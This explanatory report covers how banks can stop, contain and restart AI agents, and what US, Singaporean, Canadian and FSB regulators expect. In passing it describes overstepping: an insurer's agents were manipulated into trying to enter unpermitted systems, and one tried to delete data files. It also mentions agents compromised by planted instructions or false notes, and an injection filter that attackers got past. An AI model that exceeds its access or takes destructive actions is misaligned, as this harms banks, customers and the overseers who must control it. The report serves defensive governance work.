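| Before an order goes out | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
| Emergency stop | No explicit kill switch | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Runaway repetition | Covered by the limits above | Disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee re-enables it |
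| Orderly shutdown | Not specified | Shut down without disrupting the market, with a plan for outstanding orders |
| Checks on the controls | Annual review, with certification by the chief executive | Annual review and test, plus stress tests at twice the recent peak volume |

The American rule concentrates on preventing bad orders, and it was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certification in March 2012, though its wording was defective. Required limits do little unless the firm connects them to the system that sends the orders.

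RTS 6 also requires a firm to be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it can only cancel everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of using one button for all its systems, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any part of them at once. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to help national supervisors apply the rules, and it briefly discusses the use of AI.

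Much of this also applies to agents. A bank could disable an agent after a set number of similar payments and require a named employee to re-enable it. It could also test the kill switch at twice the normal load. But the comparison fails in several ways.

An exchange holds unexecuted orders in one place and accepts a standard message to cancel them. An agent may work across a ledger, an email system, a credit bureau and a supplier's website, and no standard message cancels actions in all of them. Many of its actions also can't be cancelled, because a letter or an instant payment is complete within seconds.

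Trading limits are also easier to define. A firm can state the largest position it will hold, but it can't define an unjustified loan refusal with a number. Finally, a conventional trading algorithm doesn't read strangers' emails, write notes for its next run or hand tasks to sub-agents. Most of the recovery work is over once a trading firm has cancelled its orders and closed its positions, whereas a bank may have to spend weeks tracing an agent's false notes.

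### From the alarm to the restart

#### Who decides, and on what evidence

Perez argues that stopping an agent is as much an institutional matter as a technical one. The bank has to decide what it can stop, who may order a stop, what evidence is enough and whose judgement counts. Duffus and May want one named person to have the authority to take each high-risk system offline, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters. The bank also needs a deputy to cover nights and holidays. In the timing example, ten minutes spent looking for someone with authority cost £600,000.

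Written triggers speed up the decision to stop an agent. For the payment agent, they might be five payments to recently changed accounts within a minute, any attempt to edit the logs, or a supplier's report of a missing payment. The employee on duty should be able to pause the agent on weaker evidence without fear of blame for a false alarm. Perez describes a case in which a visible stop button was not enough. In February 2026, people at a Massachusetts station walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them.

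When a supplier runs the agent, the named person may have no power to stop it. Duffus and May advise banks to check that their contracts grant that power and require prompt notice of incidents and model changes. Even without the supplier's help, the bank can still block the agent's requests at its own systems.

#### Keeping the evidence

After revoking access, the bank should copy the agent's memory, prompts, queue and logs before anyone deletes or restarts anything. Wang and colleagues warn that an abrupt shutdown can corrupt the agent's stored state, which is another reason to rely on other systems' logs instead of the agent's own record of its actions.

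#### Reversing actions and correcting records

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In the timing example, if the bank revokes the credentials after 15 minutes and cancels the queued payments, 150 payments worth £300,000 have already left. Staff should contact the receiving banks at once, starting with the largest payments, because a thief will try to move the money on. The bank also still owes the genuine suppliers, so it has to pay all 450 invoices to the right accounts.

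Correcting the records takes longer than stopping the agent. A compromised collections agent may have added charges, written false notes and reported missed payments to a credit bureau. The bank can reverse the charges in its own ledger, but it has to ask the bureau to correct its file, and it has to find every lender or department that has already used the false information. It is usually better to reverse the agent's changes one by one, using the log, than to restore the previous night's backup, which would erase a day of genuine repayments along with the false entries.

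Other agents shouldn't read the affected records until staff have corrected them, because those agents could copy false notes elsewhere, and the log of the first agent's changes wouldn't show the copies. If a faulty data feed caused the error, staff also have to repair it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for the repair to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the bank, a platform provider or both. A contract should settle this before an incident.

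#### Telling customers and regulators

A customer who has received a false demand for payment needs to know that the debt doesn't exist, that the bank has corrected its records, and whom to contact if another lender has refused them credit. The bank should notify everyone the agent affected, including people who never complained. It identifies them from its logs, so a bank with poor logs may have to write to every customer the agent could have reached.

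Regulators will want to know what happened, when the bank noticed and how it stopped the agent. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that the plan should name who notifies the regulator and the customers. The person running the technical response is a poor choice for this, because both jobs are urgent at the same time.

#### When the agent may return

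Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. A bank therefore has to write its own conditions. For the payment agent, they might be:

- staff know the cause and have removed it;
- the agent has new credentials, and nothing accepts the old ones;
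- staff have corrected the affected records and cleared the agent's memory of false notes;
- the original attack or faulty record no longer produces a wrong payment in a test;
- someone other than the agent's owner has approved the restart.

The agent should return with fewer powers, perhaps with a person approving every payment for the first week. Anthropic similarly restored access to its models in stages after the June withdrawal, once it had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around their safeguards.

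Resuming a paused agent can cause errors. Khan found that in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, an action completed before a pause could run again when the agent resumed, so a supplier could receive the same payment twice. The payment system can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting any repeated reference.

Fixing only the exact cause of an incident is another common mistake. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live prices. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. The same risk applies to the AIR system, which writes new rules after an incident to block similar ones. Xiao and colleagues found that rules written by a language model could be nearly as effective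 as those written by developers. However, a rule against one false supplier won't help if the next thief changes an existing supplier's details.

#### Rehearsal

"A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," Chabria said. In a useful rehearsal, staff would put harmless, clearly marked payments in the queue, start a sub-agent and schedule a job for an hour later. They would then stop the agent without warning and see whether anything still went out. They should also time how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and revoke access, since these times determine the loss. They should test the fallback separately, preferably on a busy day.

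### How prepared are banks?

The most widely quoted figure on banks' preparedness for AI incidents comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). In April 2026, the company, which sells compliance services to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which part of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 38%, kill-switch protocols by 34%, and compensating customers or preparing for attacks by the remaining 28%.

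The survey doesn't support American Banker's headline, "72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting". The 72% is the combined share of the two leading answers. Respondents had to name their weakest area, so someone at a bank with a working kill switch could choose it if everything else was stronger, and someone at a bank without one could choose regulatory reporting. The survey sampled individuals, not banks. The company's own press release (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) also misstated the result, describing the 34.35% who chose kill switches as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

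About a third of the professionals surveyed consider stopping a model their bank's weakest point in an incident. The survey can't show how many banks have a kill switch, or whether existing ones would stop a payment that is already queued.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from the public AI Incident Database and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the harmful AI system. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority. The cases come from many industries, and the database probably misses incidents that someone stopped before they did any harm, so the true share of successful stops may be higher. A bank's payment agent could have both weaknesses if no switch can halt its payment queue and nobody on duty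 has the authority to halt it.

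## What do US bank supervisors expect?

US bank examiners now ask whether a bank can shut down its AI systems and who has the authority to do so. But the federal banking agencies have no rulebook for AI agents, so a bank without a kill switch doesn't break any AI-specific rule. They rely mostly on *supervisory guidance*, a regulator's statement of what it expects. Examiners use it when they inspect a bank, but it isn't binding law.

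Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which include most of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks, and state agencies examine these banks too.

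### The April 2026 guidance leaves agents out

From 2011, US banks managed their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. It told banks to review each model at least once a year and to have the board or its delegates approve model policies annually, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

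On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no schedule for reviews. Instead, a bank decides how closely to examine a model based on its purpose and how much its output affects business decisions. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

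A footnote excludes agentic AI from the guidance, along with generative AI (which produces text or other content), because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should guide how it controls any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Agents are therefore still subject to supervision, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, and fall under the same general expectations as everything else a bank does.

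The guidance can apply to only part of a decision. Suppose a credit-scoring model estimates a 4% chance of default, and an agent uses the estimate to set a customer's credit limit. The guidance covers the model but not the agent. Its checks should reveal an inaccurate model, but if the agent reads the estimate from the wrong customer's file, the model will pass every check and the customer will still get the wrong limit.

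Some of the guidance would be useful for agents anyway, though a bank has to decide for itself whether to apply it to them. The guidance advises banks to assess the risk of all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Agents can have the same problem, for example when one false loan record misleads the collections, credit and service agents at once.

### What examiners were asking by the summer

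In its May 2026 report on risks to banks, the OCC had already supported banks' "measured approach" to adding agents to their core operations, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC noted that banks might come to use agents for major financial decisions. It also listed difficulties, including explaining what an AI system did, testing whether it works as intended, and *data poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of data that a system relies on.

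By early July 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. The article summarises a Reuters report that relied on three people with knowledge of the examinations. Examiners were asking banks:

- what technical limits they place on an AI system, and how people review its work;
- whether a kill switch exists;
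- which employees can step in when a system fails, and what the written backup plan is;
- whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's own;
- how the bank would disentangle itself from a vendor with a compromised system;
- whether AI tools use information they have no permission to use.

The agencies asked their questions mainly to gather facts and didn't require particular practices. But the questions about vendors go further than the April guidance. The 2011 guidance called for banks to keep contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, and Sullivan & Cromwell note that the April guidance doesn't explicitly do so.

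A bank could truthfully tell examiners that it has a kill switch even if queued payments would still go out after someone used it. Examiners would learn more from the results of the bank's last shutdown rehearsal, including how long staff took to stop the final payment.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in a May speech that banks were relying on existing frameworks to guide their use of AI. Tolomia quotes her as saying that supervisors "should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

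In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, but the OCC supervises most of the largest, which have national charters.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, a framework specifically for examining banks' use of AI. Super Intelligence, or SI, has been the US administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since that autumn and doesn't imply superhuman ability. The framework covers everyday uses such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it more relevant to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance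 still applies to older kinds of AI.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may judge the risk by those consequences, by how much authority the agent has to act, and by how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

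Suppose a bank uses a short program, with no language model, to pay every invoice that matches its supplier file. If a fraudster changes an account number in the file, the program will pay the fraudster every time. An advanced model that summarises meetings could make stranger mistakes, but an employee can read the summary before acting on it. The April guidance would probably cover neither system. It excludes the payment program because fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them don't count as a model, and it excludes the summariser because it is generative. A bank that used the April definition to decide which systems need attention could overlook the payment program, even though it is the riskier of the two.

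#### Six pillars and sixteen components

The framework groups sixteen components, or areas of control, under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column shows how each pillar applies to the agent that pays 400 supplier invoices a day.

| Pillar | Components | What a bank might show an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A written mandate to pay invoices but not to edit supplier records |
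| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An estimate of how much the agent could misdirect before anyone noticed |
| Control | Human oversight, in or on the loop; data governance and privacy; cybersecurity; legal compliance; managing model risk | Payment caps, checks on account numbers and restricted credentials |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight, as above; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named employee who answers for the agent and receives reports of errors |
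| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A way to stop the agent, trace its payments and pay urgent invoices by hand |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results, complete logs and a review by someone outside the team that runs the agent |

Most of these are ordinary areas of bank control, and the framework describes how AI changes each of them. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), goes through the components.

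*Data governance* covers the quality of data, its lineage, who can use it and how long the bank keeps it. It also covers data that the AI system creates, such as outputs, logs and feedback. This is important for agents that reread their own notes, since Chen and colleagues' simulation showed that false notes can multiply without any new error from outside. The framework sets no numerical standards, such as a maximum age for a balance or an acceptable share of wrong records, so a bank has to set these limits based on the harm that a wrong action would cause.

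The *operational resilience* component comes closest to addressing containment. For agents with more autonomy or more serious consequences, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent, keep essential work going and repair the damage. The component also covers customers' own agents that reach the bank through its website or other channels. A bank can't switch those agents off, so it would suspend them by refusing their requests.

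*Cybersecurity* includes control over identities and access, the integrity of data and models, and recovery after an attack. The framework suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the *attack surface*, everything an attacker could exploit. On this view, letting the payment agent edit supplier records increases the bank's exposure even if the agent never edits one.

*Testing* can vary in range, rigour, frequency and independence with the importance of the use. *Performance monitoring* should complement it by tracking both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, a shared data feed that rarely fails can easily pass a test of average accuracy, even if a failure could cause serious harm.

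Morrison Foerster describes *human-on-the-loop control* as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right amount of oversight depends on the volume of work. An employee watching an agent that makes 30 payments a minute has little practical ability to stop a wrong one unless the payments wait in a queue or the employee can pause them all at once.

#### Two agents, two levels of risk

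The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a use. The table shows how these factors apply to an agent that drafts internal notes about customers and to the payment agent.

| Factor | Agent that drafts internal notes | Agent that releases payments |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | A misleading note | Money in the wrong account |
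| Reversibility | Staff can correct the note | The bank may never recover a final payment |
| Customer and financial impact | Indirect | Direct, with £800,000 going out on a normal day |
| Autonomy | An employee decides whether to use the note | It pays without approval below a set amount |
| Sensitivity of the data | High if it reads customer files | High, because it reads account details |
| Explainability | A reader can compare the note with the file | The bank needs a record of why it made each payment |
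| Provenance | Depends on the vendor and the data | Depends on the vendor and the data |
| Scope of permissions | Reads files and saves drafts | Submits payments |
| Links to other systems | Few, if only people read the notes | The supplier file and the payment system |

The payment agent belongs in a higher tier. It needs payment caps, independent checks on account numbers, approval of unusual payments and a rehearsed way to stop it. For the drafting agent, it may be enough to restrict which files it can read and have staff check its notes before using them. However, the two agents may need equally strict privacy controls because both read sensitive information.

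The drafting agent's tier could also change without any change to the agent. Suppose the bank lets its collections agent read the notes. The sentence "customer missed March instalment" used to be a draft that an employee would check, but now it can trigger a payment demand. The framework suggests assessing a use before launch and again after a material change. Connecting a second agent to the notes should count as a material change, even if the drafting agent's model and prompt stay the same.

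### How much force does the framework have?

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its suggestions are illustrations, so they often describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners should adjust their work to the size of the bank and the importance of each use.

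The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a payment agent sends money to the wrong supplier, the loss is an operational risk, as it would be if a clerk had made the payment, and if an agent breaks a consumer protection law, that is a compliance risk. The bank should still identify, measure and control any risk that AI adds in each category.

A bank doesn't need a separate *risk appetite* for SI either. This is a statement of how much of that risk the board will accept, and the board may choose to set one. The framework also implies no duty to add up AI risk across the whole bank. That spares banks some paperwork, but if each department assesses its own agents, the bank could miss that they all read the same faulty record. The OCC suggests looking for ways AI can carry risk from one area to another, so an examiner could still ask about shared data sources.

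#### What an examiner can criticise

The OCC's regulation on guidance, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, bars examiners from criticising a bank simply because it didn't follow guidance. This includes issuing a *matter requiring attention*, a formal criticism that the bank has to address. The OCC can't take enforcement action for that reason either. But examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound practice, and they may criticise a specific practice that could endanger the bank, harm consumers or break the law.

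Suppose an examiner finds that the payment agent's queue keeps running after staff revoke its credentials. The examiner can write that this threatens the bank's safety because a thief could go on taking money after the bank discovered the theft. The examiner can't write that the bank has violated the framework's section on operational resilience, but the result for the bank might be much the same as if they could.

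The April guidance has a similar limit. The agencies say that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism, but they add in a footnote that they may still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. The OCC's revised policy also allows it to take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that might not prompt the same response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

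A large bank would therefore be unwise to ignore the framework, even though compliance is voluntary. Morrison Foerster similarly describes the document as a guide to what examiners may consider.

### Existing duties that still apply

Most of a bank's legal duties don't depend on the technology it uses. Several already apply to agents:

- A bank can't pass its responsibility to a supplier. In a July 2024 joint statement about companies that help banks offer deposit accounts, the FDIC and other agencies warned that the bank remains responsible for legal requirements even when a third party does the work. The same principle would apply to a vendor's agent that checks customers' identities.
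- Under Regulation E, a bank has to investigate and resolve certain disputes about consumers' electronic payments within set periods. An agent's mistake doesn't give the bank more time.
- A lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons, or at least offer them. If an agent made the decision, the bank needs records good enough to explain it.
- Information security standards require a bank to protect customer information and to oversee the service providers that handle it. They cover an agent that can read customer files even if it can't move money.
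- Certain large banks also have to meet the OCC's heightened standards. The contents of CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 30* include a risk governance framework, a risk appetite statement and internal audit. Such a bank needs no separate appetite for SI, but its general one should take account of what its agents can do.

These duties determine who must remedy the harm an agent causes, and they give banks a strong reason to prevent it. They offer much less guidance on how to design agents. For example, Regulation E requires a bank to resolve a customer's dispute, but it doesn't specify how often an agent should refresh a balance.

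For more practical help, a bank can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It takes general advice on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and adapts it for financial firms. The framework is voluntary, and following it doesn't release a bank from any of the duties above.

### Should there be binding rules?

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the agencies withdrew SR 11-7 without putting anything in its place for agents. It accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful adoption. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in one process, one agent's output becomes another's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible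 for an error that passes between them.

The article also argues that banks may bear more of the losses than they expect. Some insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors' contracts often limit liability to 12 months of fees. Suppose a bank pays £200,000 a year for its payment agent, and a faulty update misdirects £900,000. Under such a contract, the bank could recover at most £200,000 from the vendor.

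Other parts of the criticism are weaker. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but it doesn't describe the test, so the figure is little use for estimating the risk at a bank. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classified SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include some guidance, so the classification doesn't mean that SR 11-7 was binding on banks.

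In September 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026). Pape reports that federal agencies had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, and that the attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Congress could create duties that bind every bank, whichever agency supervises it. The OCC's framework, which appeared six weeks after the warning, answers part of the criticism because it covers agents and accountability for them. However, it is not binding and is written for the OCC's own examiners.

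The agencies mainly argue that the technology changes too quickly for fixed requirements. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. Experience with the 2011 guidance gives the agencies another reason to avoid detail. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and the OCC's own comments indicated that examiners and banks had applied that guidance more strictly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. A small bank could spend money documenting simple models that posed little risk.

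Supporters of this approach also say that banks still have obligations. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing risk expectations still apply, and that the exclusion leaves banks with the challenge of adapting faster than regulators can write rules. This is legally correct but less reassuring in practice, because two banks could read the same general expectations and build very different controls, and neither would know whether its own were good enough until an examiner objected or something went wrong.

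Neither supporters of binding rules nor supporters of flexible guidance offer evidence that their approach would lead to fewer losses from agents. The history of automated trading gives some support to each side, since SEC Rule 15c3-5 was binding but didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses. Examiners would have had to test Knight's controls to find the weakness, whether or not the rule was binding.

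A binding rule is easiest to justify when it doesn't depend on a particular technology. For example, a rule could require a bank to name someone who can stop each high-risk agent, make the stop cover queued actions, and test it every year. That rule would still make sense after the bank had changed models several times. Requiring a particular filter against planted instructions might stop making sense sooner, since attackers in one experiment learned to get past such a filter within six rounds of rewriting.

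The agencies may add to their guidance. In April, they said they plan to ask for public comment on how banks manage the risks of AI, including agents. Goodwin sees this as a sign that formal guidance will follow, and advises banks to strengthen their controls before it arrives.

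## What do regulators outside the United States expect?

Regulators in Singapore, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly apply existing rules to AI agents, much as the US agencies do. Singapore and Canada issued guidance in 2026 that covers agents, but it isn't law. The EU and the UK have more binding rules, though most of them predate banks' use of agents.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which co-published the voluntary SAFR proposal, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Failing to follow MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but it can affect how risky MAS considers a bank to be.

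Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that MAS wants boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountabilities and a stated risk appetite. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the other main expectations are that institutions manage risks throughout an AI system's life, manage the risks of outside suppliers, and match their effort to the risk.

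The guidelines take effect in two stages. The last column applies them to the agent that pays 400 supplier invoices a day.

| Date | Part of the guidelines | What a bank might have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Sections 3 and 4: oversight and risk management systems | A named person who answers for the agent, and an assessment of its risk |
| 7 October 2028 | Sections 5 and 6: life-cycle controls and capability | Controls on its data, tests, monitoring, and staff who can run them |

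Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the November 2025 draft, which covered the same four subjects and gives an idea of the detail. Under the draft, a bank would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. As under the OCC's framework, the payment agent would rank above an agent that only drafts internal notes, even if both ran on the same model.

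The draft's life-cycle controls included data management, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change control. These controls are the most likely to catch a false loan record, but they belong to the second stage. A Singapore bank could therefore meet the 2027 expectations by identifying a risky agent and naming someone responsible for it, and still have a year to finish its data controls. MAS's existing technology risk rules apply in the meantime.

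Under the MAS guidelines, a bank is accountable for AI in the services it delivers even when a third party developed or operates the system, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a vendor's update makes the payment agent misread credit notes as invoices, the bank is responsible for the resulting payments.

MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, Tan reports. Until then, banks can use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026 with a consortium of 24 financial firms and other partners. The toolkit also covers agents and includes a handbook of practical guidance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Know Your Agent, the planned protocol for customers' agents, is a separate project.

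Another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published a voluntary framework in January 2026 for agents in any industry. It advises organisations to:

- assess an agent's risks and limit its powers before launch;
- make people meaningfully accountable for it;
- use technical controls throughout its life;
- give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

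IMDA's framework deals with agents more directly than MAS's guidelines do, but it isn't specific to banking. A bank still has to decide for itself how old a balance can be before an agent should stop relying on it.

### Canada

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), comes closest to describing how an agent amplifies a data error. OSFI warns in its July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, that a language model is more likely to produce false output when its data is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. An agent can then act on that output and set off "unvalidated downstream actions".

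For example, a collections agent might find that the ledger shows an instalment as paid but the collections file shows it as overdue. If the model invents an explanation, such as a payment that later bounced, the agent may send a demand and add a fee.

Measures to stop an agent from inventing information would not have helped the borrower whose £240 sat in a holding account, because the loan record itself was wrong.

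OSFI suggests the following measures, among others:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Origin of data | Record where data comes from, preserve its lineage and restrict inputs to approved sources |
| Agent identity | Give each agent its own identity, only the access it needs, and credentials that expire quickly |
| Tools | List the permitted tools and route requests through a gateway that can refuse them |
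| Approval | Require approval at set points before high-impact actions |
| Isolation | Send records of agents' activity to security monitoring, so that it can automatically block access or isolate a system |
| Fallback | Test failures and outages, and keep a manual way of doing the work |

OSFI also warns that shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability.

Some of the advice suits assistants better than agents. OSFI suggests treating AI output as one input to a decision, not as the final outcome. That works when an employee reads a draft, but the payment agent's output is a submitted payment. The bank can apply the principle only by putting another check between the agent and the payment system.

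Banks may also struggle to provide the manual fallback. Replacing the agent in the earlier example, which makes 30 payments a minute, would take 90 people. Testing failures, as OSFI suggests, would at least reveal the problem before an incident.

#### Suppliers and changes

An agent's behaviour can change when someone updates its model, prompt, data source or tools, even if nobody at the bank meant to change it. OSFI therefore suggests treating these as controlled technology assets, with the same change procedures as other important software. If a bank edits the collections agent's prompt to make its letters firmer, it should record and test the edit before the agent contacts customers.

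Suppliers may also start using AI without the bank noticing. OSFI suggests requiring them to disclose whether and how they use it to deliver their services. For example, a supplier whose clerks type invoice details into the bank's system might replace them with a language model. The payment agent would still receive the same fields in the same format, but instead of scattered typing errors, they may contain the same misreading on every invoice from one issuer.

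#### The bulletin's status

OSFI calls the measures "sound practices" that institutions "can consider". It links them to guidelines that already apply to Canadian banks: B-13 on technology and cyber risk, E-21 on operational resilience and B-10 on third parties. The bulletin adds no separate rules for agents, but a bank that let every agent share one powerful login would have trouble showing that it met B-13's expectations on access.

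OSFI also refers banks to E-23, its model risk guideline, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI. The US agencies, by contrast, excluded agents from their model risk guidance in April 2026.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It can't impose rules on banks, but national regulators often draw on its work. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for comment on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

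The draft described several controls on agents:

- **Identifiers.** A bank assigns each agent an individual identifier and keeps a record of it.
- **Prohibited actions.** It defines what an agent may never do, and what it may do only with a person's approval.
- **Dual authorisation.** Transactions above a certain value need a person's approval or two separate authorisations. The bank may also keep the agent out of the payment system and have a person carry out its payments.
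- **Kill switch.** People can halt or constrain the system. This ranges from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

The FSB left the value threshold to each bank. If the payment agent's threshold is £5,000, the twenty payments of £4,900 in the earlier fraud example would all go out without approval, so dual authorisation also needs a cumulative limit. Keeping the agent out of the payment system is safer, but the bank loses much of the saving from the agent if a person has to review each of the 400 daily payments.

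#### Checking the people who check the agent

The FSB draft was stricter about human oversight than most guidance. It said people must have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it suggested examining the pattern of their decisions. An employee who approves every payment the agent proposes may not be reading them, while a high rejection rate may mean the agent is unsuited to the job.

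The bank can't determine which explanation is right from approval rates alone, since an employee who approves 300 correct payments in a month has done the job properly. It would learn more by planting known errors in the queue, as described earlier.

The draft also recommended watching which tools and databases an agent uses. A payment agent that starts searching customers' loan records may have exceeded its mandate, even if its credentials allow the search and it hasn't moved any money.

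#### Testing before and after launch

In its draft, the FSB said a bank should set its standards for acceptable performance before it sees an agent's results, because it may otherwise be tempted to lower them. The FSB acknowledged that this is harder for agents than for simpler systems. It suggested testing how agents behave with one another and having staff try to persuade them to break their limits.

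In one of the draft's examples, a financial institution pairs an agent with a language model for some operational tasks. Because the model's output can vary, the agent might repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned work. The institution bars the agent from financial transactions until it has tested the agent further, and then reviews a sample of its actions.

Sampling can catch a slow theft, but usually not at once. Suppose staff check a random 8 of the payment agent's 400 daily payments, and a thief is redirecting one payment in 50. If staff recognise every redirected payment they see, the chance of finding at least one is:

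```
in one day:       1 − 0.98^8   = about 15%
in ten days:      1 − 0.98^80  = about 80%
```

On average, staff would discover the theft after about seven working days, when the thief had taken roughly £110,000. If the bank instead waited 30 working days for suppliers to complain, it would lose £480,000. But staff can recognise a redirected payment only if they can check the account number against a source other than the file the thief changed.

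The final report, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), also contains rare evidence from a financial firm's own tests. A large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The risk therefore exists outside researchers' simulations, but a single case can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

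#### What changed in the final version

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. It called for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent should seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. A recently changed account number, as in the SAFR example, would be one trigger. Separate software should enforce it, because a compromised agent may not ask for approval.

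The FSB also removed a suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a new employee told to recover more money from late borrowers would normally understand that inventing fees is forbidden, while an agent may need an explicit limit. The comparison with employees is still useful for setting permissions.

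The practices remain voluntary, and the FSB doesn't present them as an international standard, but they could still influence inspections. In *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a note on the draft, the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations.

#### When a supplier won't explain its system

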